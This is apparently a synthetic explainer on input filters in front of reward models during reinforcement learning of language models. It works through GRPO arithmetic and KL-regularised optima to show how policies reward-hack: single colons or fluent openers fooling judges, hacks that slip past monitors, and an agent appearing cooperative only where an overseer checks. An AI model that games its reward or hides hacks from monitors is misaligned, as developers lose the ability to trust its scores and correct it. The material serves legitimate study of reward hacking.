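# Input filters on reward models during reinforcement learning: when the filter becomes part of the reward

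## What is an input filter on a reward model, and where does it sit in training?

An input filter on a reward model is a check that a text must pass before the reward model's score for it counts. Developers use such filters when they train language models by reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Short strings, sometimes a single colon, can receive undeserved high scores, and a filter is a simple way to stop them from earning any reward.

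### The training loop

The language model being trained is called the *policy*. Each round begins with a prompt, such as a maths problem. The policy writes several outputs, which differ because it picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its own probabilities. A scorer gives each output a number, called the reward. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in high-scoring outputs, lowers it for those in low-scoring outputs, and starts the next round with the updated policy. The policy does not need to see a correct solution, and the developers can convey what they want only through the reward.

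A scorer can be a reward model, a judge or a verifier. A *reward model* is a neural network that has learned to score from examples, often pairs of responses with the better one labeled. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, describes a reward model for helpfulness trained on 66,000 such pairs. A *judge* is a language model prompted to give a grade. A *verifier* checks an output against something fixed, such as an answer key or a set of tests for a program. These categories can overlap. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a judge that does a verifier's job. It takes a question, a reference answer and the policy's response and returns YES or NO, which the pipeline turns into a reward of 1 or 0.

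A common algorithm for the update step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of G outputs for the same prompt and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of output i, std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and A_i is the output's *advantage*. Training raises the probability of outputs with positive advantages and lowers it for those with negative ones, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 outputs and *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16, but four outputs are enough to show the arithmetic. If one answer is right and three are wrong, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong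 one gets −0.58.

A reward of 0 therefore makes an output less likely if others in its group scored higher, but has no effect if they all scored 0 too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) likewise states that when most outputs in a group have the same score, the group adds almost nothing to the update, however many of its outputs were wrong.

GRPO's objective usually includes a second term, the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In training, it compares the policy's token probabilities with those of a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The algorithm multiplies the divergence by a coefficient β and subtracts the result from the objective it maximises, which penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. *DeepSeekMath*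 describes a penalty of this kind as the standard guard against over-optimising a reward model.

How much protection the KL penalty gives depends on its settings. The coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, whose developers also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the point of comparison moved during training. Some recipes omit the penalty, as *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) does to encourage exploration. The penalty depends only on distance from the reference model, so a trick for fooling the scorer and a better method of proof are penalized equally if they are equally far from it.

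### A judge that approves a colon

Zhao and colleagues found the problem in a failed training run. Their policy stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct. Outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply. The researchers then tested responses with even less content on a range of judges, and found that judges could mark even a single colon as correct.

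This is token-level inflation, in which a few tokens raise the score without contributing anything to the answer. If a colon replaces one of the three wrong answers in the example above and the judge approves it, the rewards become 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the colon gets an advantage of +1, the same as the correct answer, while the two genuine but wrong attempts get −1. A colon is also far easier to write than a correct solution, so the policy has an easy way to get a full score.

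An input filter on a reward model screens the text that the reward model receives, which is the policy's output. Much of the literature on filtering instead deals with outsiders who type hostile prompts into a chatbot or hide instructions in an email. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, look only at the response field of the judge's prompt, and only at strings that a policy could plausibly write on its own during training. Such strings can spread without an attacker, because if random sampling produces one that the judge overrates, the update makes it more common.

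### What the filters measure

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of a detecting filter. The filter computes a score M for the prompt and response, and blocks the text before it reaches the judge if M is above a threshold τ. Filters differ mostly in the score they use as M.

The classic choice is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) gives the formula as

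PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1}) )

where N is the number of tokens, the sum runs over all of them, and P is the probability that the measuring model gives to token w_i after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the measuring model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Fluent prose scores low and random strings score very high. That makes perplexity a natural check, since reward models can rate gibberish above good answers, as Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) show in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. A fluent opener like "Thought process:" is another matter, and there is no particular reason for it to trip the filter.

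The threshold usually comes from text that the developers trust. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) sets it at the highest perplexity found in a set of ordinary GPT-4 answers, so that none of those answers would fail. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* instead measures perplexity with the small model GPT-2 and uses fixed limits, flagging anything above 100 or below 5. The lower limit can catch text that is suspiciously predictable, such as one phrase repeated over and over.

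Perplexity averaged over a long text can hide a short bad patch. For example, 480 tokens of prose with a perplexity of 10 and 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 10,000 have a combined perplexity of only about 13. *Windowed* perplexity addresses this by cutting the text into short stretches and flagging the whole text if any stretch has too high a perplexity. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) used windows of 10 tokens, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* used 32, and *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* used half-overlapping windows of 50. Both versions can reject good text that is hard to predict, such as a web address, a line of dense code or a chemical name. The windowed version is more prone to this because one such item can fill a window.

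Another kind of filter looks for special tokens, which are reserved markers for where a turn begins or a text ends in a language model's input. A policy that writes one into its answer may cause the judge to misidentify which part of the prompt is the answer. The filter usually deletes the markers and tidies the whitespace before scoring; Li, Wu and Liu tested both steps together. Deleting the markers would remove the examples from a correct explanation of how chat formats work. Tidying the whitespace can ruin a correct Python program, since Python uses indentation to mark code structure.

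Length and empty-answer checks are cruder. They reject outputs that are below a minimum number of tokens or contain only punctuation, and often those above a maximum length too. A lone colon would fail, but so might "7", a correct answer to "What is 3 + 4?". A sound derivation can also hit the token limit before it finishes. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that penalising such cut-off responses adds noise to the reward.

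Format and language checks are already routine in large training runs. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a format reward for placing the reasoning between designated tags, and a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the target language. Its developers added both to the rest of the reward, so they adjust the score rather than act as gates, but they act on the same text at the same point in the training loop as an input filter. A format check can reject a correct answer over notation, such as when the answer key has "1/2" and the policy writes "0.5". A language check lowers the score of a good answer that quotes a passage in the original French.

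The last kind of filter is a classifier that looks for cheating. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) call it a monitor in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. It is a language model or a keyword detector that reads what the policy produces during training and flags undesired behaviour. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* covers a coding task where the policy can overwrite the tests that grade it, a medical chat where it can flatter the user, and a biography task where it can invent facts. A monitor for the coding task might well reject an honest solution that includes some test code.

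Published training runs with a perplexity filter in the loop are rare. One example is *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025), in which the policy invents tasks, assesses eight times whether it could do each one, and earns a reward for agreeing with itself. During spot checks, the researchers saw the tasks drift towards the trivial and the needlessly complicated, with certain keywords that made agreement easy. They added three checks, which remove tasks that overlap too much with earlier ones, tasks with listed keywords such as "image" or "video", and tasks whose perplexity under the base model is above a fixed threshold. However, the reward is still self-agreement, with no separate reward model behind the filter. Most evidence about filters in training must therefore come from format checks, verifiers and monitors in the same position.

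### What happens to a refused output

Flagging an output settles nothing until the pipeline does something with it. It can score the output zero, give it a negative reward (a *rejection penalty*), drop it from the update (*screening*), draw a replacement from the policy, or clean the text and score what is left. In the group of four from before, with one correct answer, two honest mistakes and a colon that the judge would approve, these choices lead to quite different updates:

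| Handling of the colon | Rewards in the group | Advantage: correct answer | Advantage: each honest mistake | Advantage: colon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1, 0, 0, 1 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Score it zero | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Penalise it with −1 | 1, 0, 0, −1 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Drop it | 1, 0, 0 | +1.41 | −0.71 | none |
| Resample, and draw another mistake | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | none |
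| Sanitise, then score | 1, 0, 0, and the score of the cleaned text | varies | varies | varies |

With a score of zero, the colon counts as one more wrong answer. The penalty pushes it down much harder, but it also lowers the group's mean to zero, so the ordinary wrong answers no longer receive any training signal. Dropping the colon or resampling gives the policy no signal about it in either direction. Resampling keeps the group at full size but takes extra computation, and a lot of it if the policy has begun to write mostly text that the filter rejects.

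Unlike the other filters, sanitising changes what the scorer reads but not what the policy wrote. The update still applies to the original tokens, including the deleted ones, so if the rest of the answer is good, the deleted tokens also receive its positive advantage. Sanitising can also fail to remove the problem. If a response is only a colon, deleting it leaves a blank, and Zhao and colleagues list a single blank space among the responses that fool judges.

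### Two errors with confusing names

A filter or verifier can err by accepting a bad output (a *false acceptance*) or rejecting a good one (a *false rejection*).

The literature mostly uses other terms, and uses them inconsistently. For Gupta and Joshi, and in work on verifiers generally, a "false positive" is a wrong answer that earns a reward, because the positive verdict is "correct". For Jain and colleagues, the positive verdict is "attack", so a false positive is a harmless text that the filter flagged, which happened with about one in ten of the ordinary instructions they tried. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) follows the same convention and measures false positives on 1,000 spam emails with no attack in them. A claim that a method halves the false-positive rate can therefore mean either that fewer bad outputs get through or that the filter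 refuses fewer good ones. Papers on monitors use the term the way the filter papers do, so it can have both meanings within a single training run that contains a monitor and a verifier.

### Fixed text and changing text

Most measurements of either error come from static tests, in which the evaluator collects a set of outputs, runs the filter or judge over them and counts the mistakes. The outputs don't change in response to the verdicts. Gupta and Joshi observe that almost all the error rates they gathered come from tests like this.

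During training, the filter's input comes from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* notes that the policy's samples closely resemble the initial model's early in training and differ more as training continues. The filter contributes to this change because its decisions help determine which outputs become more likely. Suppose that a filter lets through one bad output in a thousand on a fixed test set, and that the judge behind it gives that output the maximum score. Running the test again finds the same single error. In training, however, the output earns a positive advantage whenever it beats its group's average, so the policy produces more like it and the next batch contains more of them. The filter's error rate rises even though its code and threshold haven't changed.

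## Why does a filter inside the training loop become part of the reward?

The training algorithm receives one number for each output, with no record of its source, so a zero from the filter has the same effect on the policy as a zero from the reward model. Training therefore maximises the combined result of the filter, penalty and reward model, which is called the *effective reward*. Writing this reward as a formula shows how strongly training pushes the policy to get past the filter, and how that depends on what happens to refused outputs.

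### Two pressures in one gradient

The derivation below does not come from a published paper, though each step is ordinary calculus. For an output y, let F(y) be 1 if the filter passes it and 0 if the filter refuses it. Let r(y) be the reward model's score and p the rejection penalty, with p = 0 when a refused output simply scores zero. The effective reward is

R(y) = F(y)·r(y) − (1 − F(y))·p

Let Z be the *pass rate*, the probability that an output from the current policy passes, and let m be the mean reward of the outputs that pass. The policy's average effective reward is then

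J = Z·m − (1 − Z)·p

Training moves the policy's parameters in the direction that raises J fastest. That direction is the gradient, ∇J, and the product rule gives

∇J = Z·∇m + (m + p)·∇Z

The term Z·∇m pushes the policy towards higher scores among the outputs that pass, and the term (m + p)·∇Z pushes it to pass more often. The factor m + p is the average reward gained by passing, since an output that passes gets m on average and one that fails gets −p. If passing outputs average 0.5, the factor is 0.5 without a penalty and 1.5 with a penalty of 1, so the penalty triples the pressure to pass. The factor also rises as the policy improves, because m rises, so a rejected output loses more reward than it did at the start.

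A policy can pass the filter more often by giving up the behaviour the filter was built to catch, by rewording that behaviour until the filter misses it, or by abandoning a legitimate style that the filter wrongly refuses. All three raise Z, and the formula does not distinguish between them. If the disguised hack scores higher with the reward model than an honest answer does, the term Z·∇m pushes the policy towards the hack. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* warns that training against a monitor could lead to evasive behaviour, and the formula's two terms show how that would happen.

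Filters make their mistakes in patterns. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which depend on a feature of the text, such as a particular word or layout. A perplexity threshold or keyword list produces the same result for the same text every time, so the policy can learn what gets through. Random errors have no pattern for the policy to learn and mostly slow training, an effect that *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models mathematically.

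*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes any evaluator as a lossy compression that maps many different behaviours to the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score. Adding a filter makes the compression a little less lossy, because the hacks it detects no longer share a score with good answers. Other hacks keep the score they had before.

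### What screening removes

Screening may avoid the problem, because a refused output gets neither a reward nor a penalty. Whether it does depends on the *baseline*, the average that the algorithm subtracts from each reward to get the advantage.

In practice the algorithm estimates the gradient from samples. For each output it multiplies the advantage, r(y) − b, by ∇log π(y), the change in parameters that makes y more likely under the policy π. Here b is the baseline. If the algorithm drops the refused outputs, the average update, with E standing for the average over the policy's outputs, is

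E[ F(y)·(r(y) − b)·∇log π(y) ] = Z·∇m + (m − b)·∇Z

When b is the mean reward over passing outputs only, it equals m, so the second term disappears and there is no direct pressure to pass. Dropping a refused output then has the same effect as giving it the average reward of the outputs that passed, so passing the filter brings no gain on average. The pass rate can still drift, because all outputs share the same network weights and a change that favours one output affects others.

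The remaining term, Z·∇m, still depends on how passing outputs score relative to one another. An undetected hack that scores above the honest answers raises m, so training makes the hack more common. Screening removes the incentive to evade the filter but not the incentive to use hacks the filter already misses.

Some of the pressure comes back if refused outputs stay in the baseline while dropping out of the update. Suppose that they enter the average with a mean score of h. The baseline is then Z·m + (1 − Z)·h, and the leftover term is

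(1 − Z)·(m − h)·∇Z

If refused outputs enter as zeros or penalties, h is below m and training again pushes the policy toward outputs that pass the filter, though less strongly than before. If they enter with the reward model's original scores, the term can change sign, because hacks often score higher than honest answers and h can then exceed m. In that case, the update pushes the policy away from outputs that pass the filter.

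Ward and colleagues ran into this while designing a method that sends the updates from flagged outputs to a separate, removable set of parameters. Flagged outputs tended to have higher rewards, so an ordinary GRPO baseline would have given the unflagged ones a negative average advantage. They thought this would make the model they meant to keep less stable, so they calculated the mean from unflagged outputs alone. In a small group, however, there may be only one unflagged output, which then serves as its own baseline and gets an advantage of zero, however good it is.

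### A group of four answers about a banana

One of Ward and colleagues' test environments shows the problem clearly because the undeserved bonus is explicit. The policy answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earns 1.0, and each use of an intensifier ("indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite") adds 0.1. The monitor flags every intensifier except "indeed".

Suppose a GRPO group contains the answers "yellow", "indeed yellow", "actually yellow" and "green". Their rewards before filtering are 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 0. The table gives the centred advantages, which are each reward minus the baseline, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

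| Handling of the flagged answer | "yellow" | "indeed yellow" (missed) | "actually yellow" (flagged) | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | +0.200 | +0.300 | +0.300 | −0.800 |
| Score it zero | +0.475 | +0.575 | −0.525 | −0.525 |
| Give it −1 | +0.725 | +0.825 | −1.275 | −0.275 |
| Screen it, baseline from passing answers | +0.300 | +0.400 | none | −0.700 |
| Screen it, baseline from all original scores | +0.200 | +0.300 | none | −0.800 |

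"Indeed yellow" ranks first in every row, exactly 0.1 above the plain correct answer. No treatment of the flagged answer can change that gap, because both answers pass the filter and every treatment shifts them by the same amount. In the last row, the advantages of the three answers left in the update add up to −0.3, so their average is negative, which Ward and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives the 0.1 gap more weight as the policy improves, even though it is much smaller than the gap between right and wrong answers. Once the policy has learned the colours and stopped writing the flagged words, a typical group might be three plain correct answers and one with "indeed", with rewards of 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. The bonus is then the only difference between the rewards, so the standard deviation is only about 0.04. After the division, "indeed" gets an advantage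 of +1.73 and the plain answers get −0.58, the same as for one correct answer among three wrong ones. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Gupta and Joshi describe, leaves out the division. The advantages would then be +0.075 and −0.025, and the push towards "indeed" would be about 23 times weaker.

### Where training is heading

Advantages describe a single step. The KL penalty makes it possible to calculate where the steps lead, because it gives the training problem an exact solution. The objective is to maximise

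E[R(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the solution. At the best policy, a small change in the probability of any output leaves the objective unchanged, apart from a constant λ that keeps the probabilities adding up to one:

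R(y) − β·( log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β)

The best policy multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward. A smaller β makes this factor grow faster.

An invented example shows what a filter does to this solution. Suppose that the reference model writes four kinds of output. Honest answers that the filter accepts make up 70%, and honest answers in a style that it wrongly rejects make up 20%. Hacks that it detects make up 9% and hacks that it misses make up 1%. The reward model gives 1 to an honest answer and 2 to a hack. With β = 0.5, the optimal shares are:

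| Kind of output | Reference model | No filter | Refused outputs score 0 | Refused outputs score −1 | Refused outputs screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, accepted | 70% | 42.7% | 86.1% | 89.8% | 64.2% |
| Honest, wrongly rejected | 20% | 12.2% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 20% |
| Hack, detected | 9% | 40.6% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 9% |
| Hack, undetected | 1% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| All hacks | 10% | 45.1% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 15.8% |

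Scoring refused outputs zero cuts total hacking from about 45% to 11%, but undetected hacks double from 4.5% to 9% and now make up most of the hacking that remains. The filter would flag only about 5% of outputs, compared with about 53% if its verdicts had no effect on the reward, so a developer who tracked only its flags would see a large improvement and miss the rise in undetected hacks. The style that the filter wrongly rejects also falls, from 12% of outputs to 3%.

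A penalty of 1 reduces hacking by only about one more percentage point, but the style that the filter wrongly rejects almost disappears.

Dropped outputs have no reward to put into the formula, so the screening column is based on the assumptions that they also contribute nothing to the KL penalty and that each output's share grows or shrinks at a rate set by its own advantage. Dropped outputs therefore keep their initial shares. This preserves the honest style that the filter rejects, but it also leaves detected hacks at their original 9% share.

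The odds between two outputs explain the pattern. For any outputs a and b,

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) · exp( (R(a) − R(b))/β )

If two outputs both pass the filter, their effective rewards are the reward model's scores, so the filter doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. It moves probability from refused outputs to passing ones, in proportion to the probability each passing output already had. In the example, the probabilities of accepted honest answers and undetected hacks therefore both double.

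The ratio also shows how much the filter's benefit depends on β. The odds of an undetected hack against an accepted honest answer start at 1 to 70, and training multiplies them by exp(1/β). At β = 0.5 the multiplier is about 7. At β = 0.25 it is about 55, and the filter reduces total hacking only from 86% to 44%. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and hacking stays above 99% with or without the filter.

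Even if the filter missed only a tenth as many hacks, so that undetected ones started at 0.1%, they would still make up about 97% of the optimal policy at β = 0.1. For them to make up only 9%, as in the first example, they would have to start at roughly three in a million.

Real training runs often use weaker KL penalties than any of these. The coefficients of 0.04 and 0.001 in the two DeepSeek papers are not directly comparable with the example's β, because the penalty's effect depends on the scale of the rewards and on how the implementation sums it over tokens, but they give no reason to expect the penalty to restrain the policy much. Ward and colleagues used 0.05 for their smallest model and zero for an 8-billion-parameter one. With β at zero, nothing in the objective keeps the policy near its starting point, and the best policy puts all its probability on the passing outputs that score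 highest.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for rewards of 0 or 1. When β is small enough, producing even a slightly larger share of accepted outputs outweighs staying close to the base model. In the exact solution, equally rewarded outputs keep their original proportions, but a real network may not be able to represent that spread. Putting nearly all the probability on one accepted output is much easier, because the network only has to learn a single sequence of tokens. A short fixed string that fools the judge and passes the filter would be especially easy to collapse onto.

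The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because it describes the end point of training and real runs stop earlier. The policy also has to sample a hack before training can reinforce it. With groups of 16, a hack with an initial probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups. A hack with an initial probability of three in a million appears in about one group in 20,000, so a short run might never sample it. A better filter can therefore delay hacking for a long time even if it barely changes the optimum.

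### When the filter cleans instead of refusing

Sanitising has a different effective reward:

R(y) = r(s(y))

Here s(y) is the text that remains after cleaning. Two outputs that clean to the same text get the same reward, so adding a string that the cleaner removes neither raises nor lowers the reward. In the KL-regularised solution, the exponential factors cancel in the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities, so that ratio is the same as in the reference model. If the reference model adds a stray end-of-text marker to 2% of the copies of some answer, the optimal policy also adds it to 2% of them. If the filter rejected those copies instead, the optimal policy would almost never produce them.

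The cleaner works well on a string whose only use was to fool the judge, because it removes the benefit without giving the policy a reason to disguise the string. But training does not discourage stray markers, so users will see them if the developers deploy the policy without the cleaner.

The 2% holds only for a given cleaned text. If the markers mostly accompany long worked solutions and the reward model scores those solutions higher, the markers will become more common along with the solutions. Markers can also become more common by chance. In a small group, the best answer may happen to contain a marker, and training then reinforces both. Such accidents should average out over many groups, but if they do not, the reward does not correct them. Only the KL penalty, if the recipe includes one, pulls the policy back.

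Sanitising protects the reward model only from texts that the sanitiser cannot output. The policy now searches over the sanitiser's possible outputs, and if one of them fools the reward model, the policy can get the same reward with any text that the sanitiser turns into it. For example, if the sanitiser deletes special markers in a single pass, the policy could write one marker inside another. Deleting the inner marker would join the two halves of the outer one. Repeating the pass until nothing changes would prevent this, but it would not stop "Thought process:", which contains no special markers and reaches the reward model unchanged.

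A cleaner can also penalize good outputs. If it collapses whitespace before a verifier runs the policy's Python code, only programs that still work afterward, such as short ones written on a single line, earn the reward. The policy would then learn to write awkward code for a reason unrelated to hacking.

To train the policy to stop producing the strings that the cleaner strips, developers can subtract a small penalty c whenever cleaning changes the text. If K is the share of outputs that are already clean, this adds c·∇K to the gradient. The penalty can also train the policy to produce such strings in forms the cleaner misses, but developers set its size directly. Unlike the factor m + p for a filter that refuses, it does not grow as the policy's scores improve.

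### Agents that someone interrupts

Researchers studied a similar problem before language models, using robots and game-playing agents. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a human shuts it down and brings it in, for a reward of 0. Going outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort. The operator wanted it to carry boxes, but the shutdowns have become part of the task.

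Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if interruptions do not bias what it learns in the long run, so that it ends up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether a learner has this property depends on its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two classic algorithms, estimate the value of each action in each situation by adding the immediate reward to an estimate of later rewards. Q-learning bases its estimate of later rewards on the best available next action, and Sarsa on the next action that actually happened.

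If an operator forces the robot to stop, Sarsa includes the forced stop in its estimate, which makes going outside look worse. Q-learning leaves the forced stop out and is safely interruptible. Sarsa is also safely interruptible if it uses a next action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one. Both results require enough exploration. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the agent must not be interrupted every time, although the probability of interruption may approach one. A filter that always refuses the same text would not meet that condition.

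*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the theory to any process that replaces the policy's chosen action with another. One of its examples allows only certain actions and divides the probability of each by Z, the total probability of the allowed actions. For a language model, this corresponds to resampling until an output passes the filter. The average reward is then m, with no factor for the pass rate, so resampling, like screening, puts no direct pressure on the policy to pass the filter.

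They also built a small test with an overseer. An agent chooses between a simulation and the real task, and can either complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In the simulation, honest work earns 0 and the exploit earns 1. In the real task they earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in the real task, the overseer checks what its policy would do in the simulation, and if the answer is to exploit, the overseer aborts the real task for a reward of −3. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and every run of a given algorithm ended with the same policy:

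| Learning rule | How it treats the overseer's changes | Learned behaviour | Reward from that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Ignores them | Picks the real task, tries to exploit, gets aborted | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa (next action drawn from its own policy) | Ignores them | Same as Q-learning | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa (next action as executed) | Adapts to changes at later steps but not to the current one | Picks the simulation and exploits there | 1 |
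| Evolution strategy (searches for the policy with the highest total reward) | Adapts fully | Behaves honestly in the simulation and exploits the real task | 3 |

None of the four algorithms did the task as intended. The evolution strategy learned to look cooperative exactly where the overseer was checking, which is equivalent to an undetected hack. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because their failures make the flawed reward obvious.

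Theory gives little support to the idea that a language model would learn to ignore its filter if developers chose the right algorithm. Q-learning ignores an intervention when the learner sees only the action that was carried out in place of its own. If the learner sees its original action and the consequences, the intervention becomes an ordinary feature of the environment, and Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning then learns to account for it. A filter that gives zero reward or a penalty is an example of the second case, because the policy's own tokens stay in the training data with a reward that already includes the filter's effect.

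GRPO also belongs to a different family, the policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested the simplest one, REINFORCE, on a problem with three actions where the environment tended to carry out the actions to which the policy gave the lowest probability. Unlike the other algorithms, REINFORCE settled on a roughly even split between two actions, and they did not give a general explanation. This gap matters less for input filters that leave the policy's outputs unchanged, because the method then follows the gradient of the effective reward.

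A more fundamental difference is whether the two settings treat the reward as correct. Orseau and Armstrong assume that it is, and that interruptions distort it. With a filter, the reward model misjudges flagged outputs, and the refusal corrects the error. A policy that ignored the filter would keep writing the hack and getting refused, like Q-learning in the overseer test. That would be easy to notice, but the resulting model would be of little use.

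In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) observed an agent adapting to a learned filter. A human watched Atari-playing agents for about four hours and blocked actions that would have led to outcomes defined as catastrophes. A neural network trained to imitate the human's decisions then took over. Whenever it blocked an action, it substituted a safe one and penalized the agent.

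In Pong, the network blocked every catastrophe, even with an agent that had previously learned to seek them out. But after mastering the game, the ordinary agent still attempted a forbidden move about once in every hundred episodes. The attempts became much rarer when the researchers switched off learning, and stopped when they also removed the randomness from the agent's choices. The researchers concluded that the agent was forgetting the penalty and having to relearn it. The agent learns from a penalty only when it does something that triggers it, so once the behaviour is rare, it gets few penalties to keep the behaviour rare.

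Road Runner was harder, because the agent could gain points by dying. If it died at the right moment, it could replay part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. The filter blocked the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for the first 16 million frames. Then the agent found that it could run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to catch it. The filter did not recognise the position, and the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the filter's training data and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

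## Does a good score on a fixed test set predict how a filter or judge holds up in training?

Perplexity filters have an excellent record on fixed test sets. In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to carry out a harmful request. A search program had made these jailbreaks by adding a 20-token string to each request and improving the string over 500 steps. The windowed filter caught every jailbreak on all five chatbots, and the plain filter caught every one on four chatbots and 99% on the fifth. The test used chatbot prompts rather than outputs on their way to a reward model, but perplexity is calculated the same way for both.

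The researchers then let the attacker adapt by giving the program a second goal, low perplexity. When they weighted this goal as heavily as they could while keeping the jailbreaks working, the strings almost always passed the plain filter, but only about one in five passed the windowed one. Shortening the string to 10 tokens raised the windowed filter's pass rate to about one in three. Jain and colleagues attributed the filter's resilience to the difficulty of searching through text. The program can only swap whole tokens, and it had trouble finding strings that were both fluent and effective. They left open whether better search methods would succeed.

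Reinforcement learning is a different kind of search because the policy writes fluent text from the start. The search only has to find a fluent output that the judge overrates, without separately optimizing for low perplexity.

### Why a perplexity filter misses fluent strings

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li and colleagues compared strings found by a search program with strings that a policy might write. They used the same language model to measure the perplexity of both kinds as continuations of the same prompt, and for each question took the string of each kind with the lowest perplexity. These perplexities were between 10^6 and 10^8 for the search program's strings and between 1 and 100 for strings that a policy could plausibly write.

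An upper perplexity limit of 100, as in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, would block the search program's strings but let the plausible ones through, except any predictable enough to fall below that paper's lower limit of 5. This comparison is rough because the two papers measure perplexity with different models. A stricter upper limit would not help much, because good answers have perplexities in the same range as the plausible strings.

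Perplexity also determines roughly how often a policy would write a string. A three-token string with a perplexity of one million has a probability of about one in 10^18 under the measuring model, while one with a perplexity of 10 has a probability of one in a thousand. Each of Li and colleagues' training runs had 8,000 outputs. Early in training, when the policy still resembles an ordinary language model, it would write the second string about eight times in that many outputs and would in practice never write the first. The near-perfect scores from 2023 therefore came from strings that a policy would have been very unlikely to write.

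Training can still lead a policy to produce improbable text. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed substitution that turned a policy's words into unrelated tokens, and trained the policy to produce gibberish. A top-ranked reward model gave this gibberish an average score of 43.8, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers and −3.4 for random tokens. A perplexity filter is most likely to work on text like this, provided that the model used to measure perplexity stays fixed while the policy changes.

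### One filter in front of two judges

Li and colleagues tested judges that compare a response with a reference answer and reply YES or NO. They collected short strings that language models were likely to write where a solution belongs, then put each string in place of a wrong response. They used six general-purpose judges and four datasets, and in 22 of the 24 combinations, at least one string fooled the judge on more than 90% of the questions.

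This measure is strict, because a question counts against the judge if any string in a large pool (936 strings in one case) fools it. The median single string fooled a judge on about 30% of questions. Failure rates were also lower when the researchers kept the wrong solution and appended a string to it. Omni-Judge, a specialised maths judge built on a Llama model, then failed on 58% of questions. The general-purpose judge Llama-3.2-3B failed on 27.5%, and none of the Qwen and Gemma judges failed on more than 23%.

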